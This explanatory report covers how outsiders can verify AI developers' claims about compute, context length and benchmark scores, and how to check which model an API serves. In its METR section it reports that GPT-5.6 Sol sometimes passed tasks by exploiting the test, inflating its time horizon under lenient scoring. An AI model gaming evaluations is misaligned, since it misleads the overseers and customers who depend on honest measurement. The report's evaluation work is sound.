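A data center's owner may not be its user. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceX, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of its capacity, so anyone who assumed the site was still training Grok would credit the compute to the wrong developer. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Cursor trained its Composer model partly there, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Satellite and aerial images don't show who uses a site, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it often doesn't know this or how much of the site each user has.

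A developer can also spread one run over several sites, and then the bound from any single site is too low. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for SemiAnalysis, described Google as the best at this. Epoch AI has projected that, if trends hold, the largest run could eventually need around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now.

The safer bound is therefore the company's total capacity, which is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 90% interval is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million, with a narrower interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI has disclosed its total power, which was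 about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Most of a company's compute doesn't go into the runs that produce its released models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and the other half for research and development (R&D). The R&D half includes small experiments, generating training data, and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If that share still held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of all its compute, and an outsider who attributed all of the compute to final runs would overestimate their share by a factor of about 20.

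These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of actual operations, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model has to write out many attempts at each task, and generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilization for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which shows how rough these assumptions are. A company that moves its chips from ordinary training to reinforcement learning could therefore cut its FLOP several-fold without any change visible by satellite.

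### What securities filings add

A company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts and is legally liable if they are false, so its accounts are better evidence than a launch post. Denain and Wu used filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The filings reported R&D compute spending of $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai over roughly a year. Final training runs took an estimated 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The filings included only total spending, so the cost of the final runs came from Epoch AI's estimates of each model's compute. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run cost, and the 90% interval for that model's cost is $5 million to $51 million.

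Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Denain and Wu assume that an H800, a close relative of the H100, rents for $1.50 to $3 per hour. At those prices, $10 billion would rent between 1.5 and 3 million H800s for the whole quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the spending is consistent with Anthropic adding chips quickly. The true number could be outside this range, since Anthropic may pay different prices.

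SpaceX's filing has more physical detail, including chip counts and megawatts. It also discloses that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The filing allows a rough check on satellite-based estimates too. Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost of Colossus 2 rose by $9.5 billion between January and early April 2026, while SpaceX reported $7.72 billion of capital spending on AI in the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The figures needn't match exactly, because a company may pay for equipment before or after the equipment starts running.

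Companies have some discretion over what they include in these documents. An earlier draft of SpaceX's filing said the first two clusters at Colossus 2 cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, but the company deleted that figure before filing.

All these totals are for a company or a site, so they don't give the parameters, training tokens or training compute of any one model, or how long a run lasted. We can infer even less about any existing model from the commitments, because they pay for chips that Anthropic will use in future years. The accounts show that Anthropic spends an enormous amount on compute, but an investor can't tell from them whether its latest model took a tenth of that or a hundredth.

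### Tokens processed per month

Some companies also announce how many tokens their models process. In October 2025, Google said it processed more than 1.3 quadrillion a month, up from 480 trillion that spring. OpenAI said the same month that its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 260 trillion a month. These figures measure use, not the number of tokens in a model's training data. Google's monthly figure is about 40 times the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

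Google's and OpenAI's token totals aren't comparable. Google's covers its products as well as its API, so it includes text that people never asked a chatbot for, such as AI summaries in search results. OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT. A total may also include input, output and the hidden reasoning a model writes before it answers. Reasoning can multiply the tokens per question, so a company's total can grow quickly without any more customers or questions.

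Revenue is a weak check on Google's monthly token volume, which would be worth $130 million at an average price of 10 cents per million tokens and $13 billion at $10. Many of the tokens are free to users, and subscribers pay a flat fee. Old prices don't help much either, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI.

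Computing capacity gives another loose check. If Google's models use 50 billion active parameters on average, which is a guess, then at two operations per parameter its monthly volume needs

$$(1.3 \times 10^{15}) \times 2 \times (50 \times 10^{9}) = 1.3 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP.}$$

The chips that Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind could do about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in a month at 10% utilization. So Google's figure is physically plausible, but a figure six times as large would be too.

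Growth rates may eventually be more informative. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model in which the world's capacity to serve tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. If this is right, the total number of tokens companies process can't grow as fast as demand for long, and an industry-wide claim that it had would deserve suspicion. One company could still grow that fast by moving chips from research to serving.

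### Why training-token counts stay unverified

A chip's power draw depends on the operations it carries out, regardless of the text it processes. Even a perfect measurement of a training run's compute would give only the product of the model's active parameters and its training tokens, not either number separately. Suppose Epoch AI's estimate of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 were exactly right and all of it were ordinary training. The run would have processed 100 trillion tokens if the model had 100 billion active parameters, or 20 trillion if it had 500 billion. Outsiders don't know how many active parameters GPT-5 has, and their estimates of its compute could be several times too high or too low.

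Repeated data adds another difficulty, because training once on 20 trillion tokens takes the same chips, time and electricity as training four times on 5 trillion. A developer could truthfully say that either run used 20 trillion training tokens, though the second used a quarter as much distinct text.

The training text takes up too little storage for anyone to detect it in a satellite image or a set of accounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's vocabulary has 129,280 entries, so a computer can store each token in three or four bytes. All 33 trillion tokens would need 100 to 130 terabytes, which would fit on seven large hard drives.

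Outsiders can check the token count of an open-weight model slightly better if the developer also states its chip-hours, as DeepSeek did for V3. For a closed model, they have to trust the developer's token count unless its hardware keeps a record of its work that others can check. Physical limits on the token count exist, but they are very high. In 90 days at 50% utilization, Colossus 2 could train a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters on about 29 quadrillion tokens, nearly 900 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V4-Pro.

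## Testing the advertised context length

An advertised context length can mean the longest input a service accepts, the length of the texts used in training, or the longest input the model still handles well. A customer can measure the accepted length in an afternoon. Outsiders can also measure the effective length, but the result depends heavily on the test and on how much accuracy they require. They usually can't verify the training length.

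### Accepted and trained length

A customer can test the accepted length by sending one text just under the limit and another just over it. The service should answer the shorter one, report how many input tokens it counted, and reject the longer one. A service could also silently drop part of a text, so the customer can plant a different random number near the start, middle and end and ask for all three.

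The advertised context length may include the model's reply. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, but TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000, which leaves 128,000 for the reply. Outsiders can check this cheaply, since sending 900,000 tokens costs $14.40 at the listed prices.

The accepted length also depends on the product. GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million tokens through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI's coding tool Codex by default condenses the conversation before it reaches 272,000 tokens, as Epoch AI points out. A million tokens is also a different amount of text for different models, because each developer divides text into tokens differently. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a study of long-document questions, measures length in characters for this reason.

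A model can accept much longer texts than it saw in training. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) trained a model on 3,000-token texts and tested how well it predicted texts of up to 20,000 tokens. An open-weight model's configuration file sometimes contains a clue about its training, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's original limit of 65,536 positions. But the file doesn't show how many million-token texts DeepSeek trained on after extending that limit, and closed models have no public configuration file.

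### Needles, chains and novels

The simplest test of effective length is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt popularized in 2023. The tester inserts one unrelated sentence into a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers, then repeats the test with the sentence in different positions and texts of different lengths. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that a sentence unrelated to the text around it is easier to find, and that the test requires only a small piece of evidence. A perfect score shows that a model can search its whole window, but not that it can follow a long argument or plot.

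Other tests plant several needles. In OpenAI's MRCR, the model reads a long artificial conversation containing several similar pieces of writing and has to reproduce a particular one. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of returning the second poem about tapirs. The model therefore has to keep track of order as well as topic. The hardest version has eight needles. However, the model only has to find and copy a passage, not draw any conclusion from it.

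In both tests, the question shares words with the passage, so a model can do well by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this overlap. For example, the planted sentence places a character, Yuki, next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with the city. It might fail because it doesn't know where the opera house is, so NoLiMa first measures a base score on very short texts and compares scores on longer texts with it. A model could also guess the right character, so the version in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* requires it to cite the planted sentence.

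RULER, a set of tests that Nvidia researchers published in 2024, adds tracing and counting. In a tracing task, the text might set X1 to 12345, set X2 equal to X1 many pages later, and set X3 equal to X2 after that. The model has to list every variable with the value 12345. In a counting task, it has to find the most common words in a long list. These tasks require information from many places but no real reading. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the counting tasks have also become too easy for the best models, and replaces them with harder ones in a newer set of tests.

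Tests that ask questions about real documents come closest to what customers do. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, people who had read a novel wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. A tester can't make a novel longer without changing the questions, so it's hard to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the material. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, has the same problem. Most models solved 25% to 35% of its tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5% to 10% of those above 32,000, but longer material is also harder to learn from. A published document may also have been in a model's training data.

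The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes results for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two tests. As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on a question-answering test. Someone who saw only the second result would reasonably conclude that the model handles 32,000 tokens well.

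### Llama 4 Scout's ten million tokens

Meta released Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 and advertised a context length of 10 million tokens. According to the launch post, Meta had trained the model at a length of 256,000 tokens, so the claim depended on Scout handling texts about 40 times longer than any it had trained on. As evidence, Meta presented a needle test and a measure of how well Scout predicted the next token in 10 million tokens of code. A model can do well on both without being able to combine facts from distant parts of a text.

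On *NoLiMa*, Scout's effective length was 1,000 tokens. Its score fell from a base of 81.7% to 21.6% at 32,000 tokens, which is about 0.3% of the advertised length. A model that fails most of these questions at 32,000 tokens is very unlikely to do better at 10 million. NoLiMa is a hard test, though, so Scout could still be useful on texts longer than a page or two.

Meta's figure of 10 million tokens described what the model could accept on hardware with enough memory, so the claim wasn't exactly false. Meta also disclosed the context length used in training, which most developers don't, so a careful reader could have seen from the launch post alone that the advertised length was far greater.

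### How the cut-off sets the effective length

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also from April 2025, accepts about a million tokens. Its base score on NoLiMa is 97.0%, and its accuracy falls gradually as the text gets longer:

| Tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 95.2% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 79.8% |

NoLiMa defines effective length as the longest tested length at which a model keeps at least 85% of its base score. For GPT-4.1 the cut-off is 0.85 × 97.0, or 82.5%, so its effective length is 16,000 tokens, under 2% of what it accepts. RULER instead uses a fixed cut-off of 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on RULER's tasks at 4,000 tokens. Applying different cut-offs to the same GPT-4.1 scores gives very different answers:

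| Cut-off | Accuracy needed | Effective length |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of base score | 92.2% | 2,000 |
| 90% of base score | 87.3% | 8,000 |
| RULER's fixed score | 85.6% | 8,000 |
| 85% of base score | 82.5% | 16,000 |
| 80% of base score | 77.6% | at least 32,000 |

The effective length varies at least 16-fold, although the model and its answers are the same in every row. Small differences in accuracy can also change it substantially. At the 90% cut-off, GPT-4.1 passes at 8,000 tokens by 0.2 points, and a slightly lower score would have halved its effective length to 4,000.

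A relative cut-off like NoLiMa's also makes weak models look better than they are. A model that scored 40% at every length would have an effective length equal to its whole window, even though most of its answers were wrong. So an effective length is only informative alongside the test, the cut-off and preferably the scores. A customer who needs 95% accuracy needs to know the longest input at which the model achieves that on similar work.

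### Scores near a million tokens in 2026

Newer models do much better. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues, of the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University, tested 26 models at eight lengths, from about 8,000 tokens to about a million. Three of their tasks are synthetic: eight-needle MRCR, collecting scattered facts, and tracing connections through a network.

*ATLAS* gives each model's average score over the lengths up to 128,000 tokens and over the whole range up to a million. The average for the long part alone follows by subtraction. In units of 1,024 tokens, the whole range is 1,016 wide, the short part is 120 and the long part is 896. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 56.62 over the whole range and 82.46 over the short part, so over the long part it averaged

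$$\frac{56.62 \times 1{,}016 - 82.46 \times 120}{896} \approx 53.2.$$

| Model | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 128,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 53.2 |

All four models accept about a million tokens. Their scores are close up to 128,000 tokens but differ by as much as 24 points beyond that. They probably score lower at the full million than in the right-hand column, which averages over a wide range of lengths.

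The ranking changes on more practical tasks, such as answering questions from a large set of passages or understanding a code repository. Over the whole range, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.4 on these, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (64.0), GPT-5.5 (56.3) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (53.7). A single model's scores can also differ widely between tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98.3 at learning a classification from examples in the prompt, but only 49.7 on eight-needle MRCR. On *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of questions about large document collections, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.2 at 128,000 tokens to 50.7 at a million.

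When a text is longer than a model accepts, the *ATLAS* software cuts out the middle and still gives the model the question, which makes some results misleading. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to eighth when the ranking included lengths above 128,000 tokens, which Huang and colleagues attribute to steep degradation. But GPT-5.2 accepted only 256,000 tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), so it never received most of the text at the two longest lengths. Much of its fall is probably due to this limit rather than to how well it used the text it received.

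Developers have released stronger models since May. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives eight-needle MRCR scores of 100% for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for 512,000 to a million. The same page gives 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier in the year. That is a large improvement in retrieval, but it leaves the test little room to measure further progress. OpenAI left the cells for Claude and Gemini models blank, so readers can't use its table to compare them with OpenAI's models. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. *ATLAS* scores on MRCR aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because *ATLAS* requires an exact match and OpenAI gives partial credit.

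Outsiders can repeat tests like these because OpenAI has published the MRCR questions. *ATLAS* uses 92 of them at a million tokens. Sending 92 inputs of 900,000 tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1,300, plus the charge for the answers. The full *ATLAS* procedure takes 1.7 billion tokens per model, or about $8,600 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million. A company about to build a product on the model could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a curious customer to spend.

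### Response time and price

In 2026 Epoch AI measured how long two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models took to start answering as the input grew. The prompts were mostly text from old books, from 50,000 tokens up to 850,000 for the GPT models and 900,000 for the Claude models, and asked only for the reply "OK". Epoch AI fitted the curve

$$T = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma x^2$$

where *T* is the time in seconds and *x* is the input length in millions of tokens. With ordinary, or full, attention, part of the work of processing the input grows with the square of its length, which makes *γ* positive. The fitted value was 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 10.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about zero for Claude Sonnet 5.

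The table gives times from the fitted curves, using straight lines for the Claude models, and the extra delay from adding 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Time at 100,000 tokens | Time at 850,000 tokens | Extra delay at 100,000 | Extra delay at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 s | 11.2 s | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 s | 18.0 s | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 s | 11.5 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
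| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 s | 20.1 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

The result for Opus 5 is much less certain than the others. Its response times were noisy, and the 95% interval for its *γ* runs from −6.3 to 9.7, which includes the value for Terra. For Sonnet 5 the interval is only −1.2 to 1.3.

Epoch AI infers that Anthropic has reduced its use of full attention, as several open-weight developers have, while OpenAI still relies on it more. This is plausible, and outsiders can rarely learn anything about a closed model's design by timing its responses. The steadily rising times are also mild evidence that the services process the whole input, because a service that discarded everything after 300,000 tokens would stop getting slower. But the test can't show how accurately a model uses the text, since every prompt asked for the same one-word reply, and it doesn't show the length used in training. GPT-6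 Astra, whose response time also curves strongly, scores 96.3% on OpenAI's longest needle test.

Price is a worse guide. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-5.6 for requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. According to aicentral's *The million token models*, Anthropic dropped its own surcharge on 13 March 2026 for models already on sale, including Opus 4.6, so the surcharge was at least partly a pricing decision. Terra and Sonnet 5 take almost the same time to start answering at 850,000 tokens, but only Terra costs extra at that length.

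## Running the benchmarks again

Outsiders can rerun many benchmarks on a closed model for little more than the price of the tokens. Their score will often differ from the published one, but the difference is evidence about the developer's honesty only if the two tests were the same. The rerun has to use the same model version, questions, harness and tools. It also has to match the model's reasoning effort (a setting for how much it works through before answering), the number of attempts, and the grader's rules for scoring replies.

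### What has to match

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter. The researchers ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total, changing one setting at a time where they could. The table shows some of the largest effects. Within each row, the model and the questions stay the same.

| What changed | Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
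|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model no longer has to stop at the first line break | RedSage-Bench | Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% |
| Output limit raised from 5 tokens to 16 | SecEval | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Grader accepts a reply that starts with the right answer | RedSage-Bench | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Unreadable replies count as wrong | CTI-Bench (one task) | Gemma-4 | 100% | 0.2% |
| Grader compares the options' probabilities instead of reading a written reply | RedSage-Bench | Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
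| Same change | RedSage-Bench | Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the original settings cut it off before it reached an answer. The fix also gave it enough room to finish reasoning. GPT-5.4 failed because the researchers used it through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects output limits below 16 tokens. Every request returned an error message, and the model got its 0.3% because letters in those messages happened to match correct answers.

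Gemma-4's score of 100% came from only two of its 1,000 replies. Both were correct, and the benchmark left the other 998 out of the total because they weren't in a form the grader could read. With the settings that Berriche and colleagues preferred, Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on the same task.

An outsider can also follow the instructions and still run a different test. The paper on CyberMetric, another of the eight benchmarks, says to sample the model's words with some randomness, but the released script in effect always picks the most likely word. This choice changed Primus-Merged's score by 40 points. The researchers had to match nine settings for each benchmark, 72 in all, and could not recover 44 of them from the documentation alone. Sometimes questions are missing too. The SecBench paper reports 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 have been released.

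A score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 is plainly implausible, so failures this large are fairly easy to catch. Smaller effects are more of a problem, because a developer could gain a few points through the choice of grading rule, scoring method or prompt style without anyone finding the result odd. Among the affected models, the median difference was 1.3 points between grading rules for written replies, 2.8 points between the two scoring methods in the last rows of the table, and 7 points between prompt styles.

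The choices also affect which model wins. When Berriche and colleagues applied one set of rules to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one of them. On the smallest benchmark, with 100 questions, the new ranking was closer to the reverse of the old one than to the old one itself. Other rules would also be reasonable, since theirs use an AI judge to read the replies. They also tested only cybersecurity benchmarks. The popular benchmarks in launch posts probably have fewer bugs, because more people have used them and had the chance to find problems.

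### How much of a gap is chance

Even a perfect rerun has sampling error, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its authors could have written. If a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, the margin of a 95% interval is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.035,$$

so the score is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. For the gap between two such models, the margin is larger by a factor of √2, or about 5 points. A launch chart that shows 82% beside 80% is therefore very weak evidence that the first model is better.

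Someone with the answers to each question can do somewhat better, because both models faced the same 500 questions and the ones they agree on cancel out. Suppose the first model alone got 40 questions right and the second alone got 25. The gap is 15 questions, or 3 points, and its margin is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{40 + 25 - 15^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.031.$$

The margin has shrunk from 5 points to 3.1, but a 3-point gap is still just within it. A reader who sees only the two totals can't do this calculation.

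Many well-known benchmarks have fewer than 500 questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has 198. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists GPQA Diamond scores of 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.2% for Inkling. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 5.7 points, only slightly less than the 6.9-point gap.

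Running the same questions many times is worth doing because it averages out the randomness in a model's replies, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Halving that error requires four times as many questions.

### One try, the best of several, or every try

A model that gives different replies to the same question has at least three possible scores. The usual one, often labeled pass@1, is the share of questions it gets right on a single try. A developer can also count a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds, or only if all of them do. If a model has an 80% chance on every question and makes five independent tries, then

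$$\text{at least one right} = 1 - 0.2^5 \approx 99.97\%, \qquad \text{all right} = 0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

Real models are less random than this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. However many attempts it got, its best-of-several score would have stayed near two-thirds.

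*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues), published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, tests models on questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer over repeated tries was enough.

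The same models look flawless, very good or a bit unreliable depending on how repeated attempts are scored, which is often given in a footnote. A customer who wants a program to process invoices unattended should care most about the score for consistency across attempts. Someone who can easily check each answer, as with a computer-checked proof, can reasonably care about the score for the best of several attempts.

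### Who reruns the tests

Most people will never rerun a benchmark themselves, but a few organizations do it regularly. Epoch AI and the company Artificial Analysis both keep leaderboards of new models. Each tests many models under a single setup of its own, so scores from one leaderboard are easier to compare than scores from several launch posts.

Epoch AI also writes its own tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results. METR, a nonprofit, concentrates on long tasks that take a model many steps.

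Governments also test models, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and don't try to check every number in a launch post. The British institute's most useful contribution for outsiders may be Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. METR (2026) moved its own tests to Inspect in January and changed some of the tasks at the same time. The new results for 14 models mostly fell within the old error bars, which is mild evidence that the choice of harness makes little difference to those tests.

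Each of these groups has some ties to AI developers. Artificial Analysis sells its data and private testing to companies, including AI developers. Epoch AI depends mainly on grants, but OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, its best-known mathematics benchmark. METR is funded by donations and doesn't charge developers for evaluations, but it has accepted free access to their models.

Access matters more than money for tests before a release, because only the developer can grant it. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, along with a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to OpenAI's harness. Ordinary customers get only the final model, and only after its release. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post.

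Anthropic had similar power over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones relied on hidden evidence. This is much better than a veto readers don't know about, but they still have to trust both METR and Anthropic about the hidden evidence.

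Once a model is on sale, its developer can't veto the publication of outside test results. METR's policy is to publish any time horizon it stands behind as soon as the model is public. But it doesn't have the staff to test every model, and its May 2026 list had no result for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Comparing each developer's score with an independent one is the natural use of this testing, but it is hard to do. Such pairs of scores were rare in the audit by Reuel and colleagues, and scores from different organizations disagreed noticeably in about half of the comparable cases. Without the developer's settings, a gap could mean exaggeration, a better harness, more reasoning effort or a different version of the model. It is therefore weak evidence that the developer lied, but a good reason to ask for those settings.

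### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has become a headline figure. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so this figure doesn't mean that a model works for 27 hours.

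To get the human times, METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If it has no usable attempt, it generally relies on an expert's estimate. Each model then tries each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6 has about a 70% chance on a three-hour task, and reaches 80% only when the task is as short as 1.2 hours. A model with a long time horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

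The figure is quite uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that set took people eight hours or more, and METR later warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so the old interval doesn't apply to it.

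The figure also covers only tasks whose answers METR can check. The models did worse on more open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In a March post about its methods, METR (2026) listed several other sources of error in the older task set. One person's time on a task can easily overstate or understate its real length by a factor of three. Fixing a mistake in the curve fitting lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop could have meant that the model had trained on those tasks, but Anthropic told METR it had not, and METR thought a few unusually good results were the more likely cause.

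A benchmark result can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes got the right result by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The lower number seems closer to what people want to know, but anyone who quotes either should say which scoring rule it uses.

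An outsider can redo the second half of METR's work. METR has published its analysis code and the results of its runs, and at least two people reanalyzed the results in late 2026. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

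The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human times. It found that a plausible systematic error in them would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

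Outsiders can't repeat most of the first half of the work, because only 34 of the 228 older tasks are public. METR keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them. An outsider can check METR's arithmetic but has to trust its account of what happened in most of the runs. The time horizon is therefore a bounded figure with wide bounds, and relying on it means trusting mainly METR rather than the developer.

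### Is it the same model?

Rerunning a benchmark through an API is a valid check of the developer's score only if the API serves the same model the developer tested. The released version of OpenAI's o3, for example, differed from the one that produced its first published scores. A provider can also update a model without renaming it, compress it to save money, or route some requests to a smaller one.

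A benchmark is a poor way to detect a provider quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model. If a model scores 80% and the provider sends a tenth of its requests to one that scores 60%, the overall score falls to 78%. That two-point drop is within the 3.5-point margin of error of a 500-question test.

Comparing the replies directly works better. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected replies to the same prompts from an API and from a copy of the model they ran themselves using the official weights. They measured how different the two collections were and compared that with the difference expected by chance, which can be estimated by repeatedly pooling the replies and splitting them at random into two groups. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, the API is probably serving something other than the official weights.

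Researchers tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, using only about ten samples per prompt, and found that 11 gave replies with a different distribution from Meta's weights. If the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, one or two of the 31 would fail by chance, so most of the 11 differences were presumably real. Compression, a bug or a different default setting could each change the replies without any intent to mislead users, and the test doesn't identify the cause or show that the service was worse.

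Mild compression is harder to detect. According to Li's summary of this research, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that tests based only on a model's text output miss it about half the time. Access to the model's token probabilities would help a lot, but most providers now restrict it.

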